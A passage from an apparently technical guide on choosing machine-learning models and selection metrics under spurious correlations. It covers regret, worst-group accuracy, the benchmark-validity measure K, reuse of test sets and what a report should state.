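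Regret here is the selected model's error minus the best candidate's error, divided by the best candidate's error. A metric called τ-risk had a higher average rank correlation than one based on inverse probability weighting (0.31 against 0.20), but it also had a higher average regret (1.39 against 1.03). The models selected by τ-risk therefore had on average 2.4 times the error of the best candidate, compared with about twice for those selected by inverse probability weighting.

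Across Saito and Yasui's 100 repetitions, the metric they propose had nearly the same average regret as its closest competitor (0.066 against 0.073) but a lower worst regret (0.56 against 0.78). A developer chooses a model only once, so the worst case matters as well as the average.

They argue that a selection metric can misestimate true performance and still pick the right candidate, as long as it is off by the same amount for every candidate. Their method therefore aims to preserve the expected differences between candidates and to reduce the random error in those differences. The developer still needs a separate estimate of the selected model's accuracy.

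Selection can also go wrong when the metric is computed on a different model from the one the developer will use. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that, like DFR, refit a trained network's last layer on group-balanced data. Developers often choose the checkpoint before refitting. On Waterbirds, four versions of the paper's training procedure had WGAs between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.4, but the same version was best both times, so choosing before refitting had zero regret. No choice among the four could have had a regret above 1.25 points, the gap between the best and worst final results.

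On CelebA, the order of selection and refitting may matter more. Refitting a single retained checkpoint gave a WGA of 86.9%. Refitting several checkpoints and then choosing among them gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on which checkpoints were in the pool.

### Benchmarks that disagree

A metric's regret on one dataset may be a poor predictor of its regret on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) document this problem for training methods by comparing published worst-group accuracies across datasets. The results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly on which methods were better, and the results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

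They propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should have three properties:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training (ERM) produces clearly different accuracies in different groups. Otherwise there is nothing to correct.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

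To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well the two explain the labels in the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{images, reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{images, ordinary model})}.$$

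A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. $K$ reflects how strongly the confounder and label are associated and also, unlike a simple measure of association, how easily the model can learn each. In modified versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose as the association got stronger and fell when noise made the background harder to use. It became unreliable when the confounder labels were noisy.

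Convergent validity is then the rate at which agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in $K$ grows. The columns for groups and methods show standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
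| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on varied backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG has none of the three properties and that MultiNLI lacks convergent validity. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so its difficulty seems to come mostly from something other than the spurious correlation. This would explain why its results differ from those on Waterbirds.

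The validity scores are less certain than they look in the table, because each comes from a line fitted to only a few points. The high score for Waterbirds may also be partly due to Citybirds, a copy of it that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. The two datasets have the same $K$, so we would expect their results to agree.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating $K$ and using whichever method did best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. By their count, this gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including one tie. Regret gives a different picture. It can be calculated for the seven image datasets where they report the best method's worst-group accuracy:

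| How the method is chosen | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best average on all benchmarks (Group DRO) | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Best average on valid benchmarks (ReSample, which draws rare examples more often) | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$ | 2.0 points | 7.7 points |

Choosing by the closest $K$ gives the best result most often, but one bad choice on MetaShift makes its average regret higher than that of always using ReSample. The comparison somewhat favours the two averages, which appear to include the dataset being tested. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world that was not included in the averages, the closest benchmark gave the best result, but by less than half a point.

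Later researchers have applied convergent validity to AI benchmarks more widely. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that some test sets meant to measure the same skill rank models in opposite orders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and finds that bias scores for different demographic groups on the same benchmark correlate much more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. A benchmark's design can therefore influence a ranking more than the property it is supposed to measure does.

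Papers still commonly average results over the standard datasets. Wang and colleagues report an average WGA of 87.0% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, 3.1 points above the next best method with the same access to group labels. Most of that lead comes from CivilComments, where it is 7.0 points, compared with 2.3 on CelebA and 0.2 on Waterbirds.

### What this implies for selection metrics

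The three properties apply fairly directly to tests of selection metrics. Selecting by validation accuracy has to give a poor choice on the dataset, or the test can't show that another metric corrects the problem. The candidates' true accuracies have to differ, because every metric has low regret when all candidates are about equally good, as with the refitted networks on Waterbirds. A metric that works on one dataset should also work on others with a similar confounder and similar validation data.

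The last condition is hard to meet with the usual datasets. Selecting by worst-class accuracy produced much better JTT models on Waterbirds than on CelebA, although both datasets have a high $K$, probably because conflicting examples are much rarer in CelebA's validation data, a difference $K$ doesn't measure. A researcher testing a selection metric should therefore vary the validation proportions as well as the dataset.

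Rankings of training methods also depend on the selection metric. Bell and colleagues chose every model by validation worst-group accuracy (WGA), which requires group labels. For developers without these labels, a method that produces fewer bad candidate models might rank higher.

### Reusing the unconfounded test set

Suppose the developer has also collected 400 unconfounded photographs, 100 from each group. Accuracy on these directly estimates how well a model performs without the confound, so it makes sense to use them to choose the model. But they then serve as validation data, and the chosen model's score on them is biased upward as usual. If 156 candidates all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best score on 400 photographs would be nearly 94%.

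The developer can avoid this by splitting the photographs, using 200 to choose the model and 200 to evaluate it once. The split should divide each group equally and keep photographs of the same bird (or scans of the same patient) in the same half. The final estimate is unbiased, but at 90% accuracy its 95% interval extends about 4 points either way.

If 400 photographs are too few to split, the developer can use another metric, such as AGA on the original validation data, to narrow the candidates down to five, and score only those five on the unconfounded photographs. In the same example, the best score would then be about 1.7 points too high instead of nearly 4. This works only if the shortlist contains a good model, so validation accuracy is a poor way to choose it. The developer should also record every time anyone looks at the test scores. If the developer changes the model because of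 a disappointing result, the next evaluation needs new photographs.

Wang and colleagues use the same group-labelled validation examples to refit each candidate's last layer and to rank the candidates. The ranking may therefore favour a candidate whose last layer fits those particular examples unusually well. This could affect which model they choose, but it doesn't inflate that model's test score, because the test results come from separate data. Ranking candidates by cross-validated WGA would reduce the problem.

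Choosing a selection metric raises the same issue as choosing a model. A researcher who tries ten metrics on a test set and recommends the one with the lowest regret has used that test set to select the metric, and should measure the chosen metric's regret again on other data.

### Choosing a metric

The right metric depends on what information the developer has. If several rows of this table apply, the developer can use one metric to choose the model and another to check it.

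| What is available | Metric | Check | Claim the developer can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder labels and at least about 50 examples per group | AGA, or WGA if no group may fail | Calculate an interval for each group, and look for unrecorded confounders | The model has this estimated accuracy when the recorded confounder is independent of the label |
| Confounder labels but few examples in some groups | Cross-validated AGA, with few candidates | Compare candidates on the conflicting examples where they differ, and run the partial confounder test | The model does or doesn't rely heavily on the confounder. Close candidates can't be ranked |
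| Several sources | Accuracy on a held-out source | Confirm that the suspected confounder predicts the label differently there | The model works on a source with a different association. It may still use a confounder that all sources share |
| Unlabelled data from the place of use | Accuracy on newly labelled examples where the leading candidates disagree | Label a random sample as well | One candidate is better than another there. Only the random sample gives an estimate of accuracy |
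| An expert who can judge explanations | Feedback accuracy | Plant a known confounder, and have a second expert judge some of the counterfactuals | The expert accepts this share of the changes that alter the model's prediction. This is not an accuracy |
| None of these | Worst-class accuracy | Remove the relevant part of the input and see whether a model can still predict the label | The model has this accuracy on data from the same source. Its accuracy without the confounder is unknown |

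The figure of 50 examples is a rough guide. With 50 in each of two conflicting groups, AGA has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so the developer needs more examples if the leading candidates differ by less than that. If a group is empty, confounder labels alone are not enough, and the developer has to collect examples for it or use another row.

For unlabelled data, the table's recommendation is to label a few examples, because agreement and confidence can both miss a shortcut. In the last row, worst-class accuracy is a reasonable choice because it sometimes reveals a shortcut that validation accuracy misses. When it doesn't, the developer gets no warning, so choosing this metric should not change the claim.

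### What to report

Readers can judge the choice of model only if they know how the developer made it. A report should state:

- **The selection metric**, the data used to calculate it, and the number of candidates, including checkpoints and hyperparameter settings.
- **Who had group labels, and when.** Wang and colleagues' results table is a good model. It shows whether each method used group labels in training, and whether it used validation groups for nothing, for selection only, or for both fitting and selection.
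- **The number of examples in each group**, separately for training, validation and test data.
- **Intervals** for the accuracy in each group and for the difference between the leading candidates. Variation between random seeds is a separate source of error and needs its own figure.
- **The result under validation accuracy.** In the four-checkpoint example, the developer would report that WGA selected a model with 90% test accuracy and that validation accuracy would have selected one with 52%.
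- **Every use of the test data**, including any results that led to a change in the model.

The source of the group-labelled data can matter more than the training method. Wang and colleagues took one trained network and refitted its last layer on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, whose smallest training group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. A table that listed both versions as "last layer retrained" would hide the difference of almost 19 points on Waterbirds.

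A report should also mark results copied from other papers, as Park and colleagues do with symbols for each source, because those papers may have used different selection metrics.
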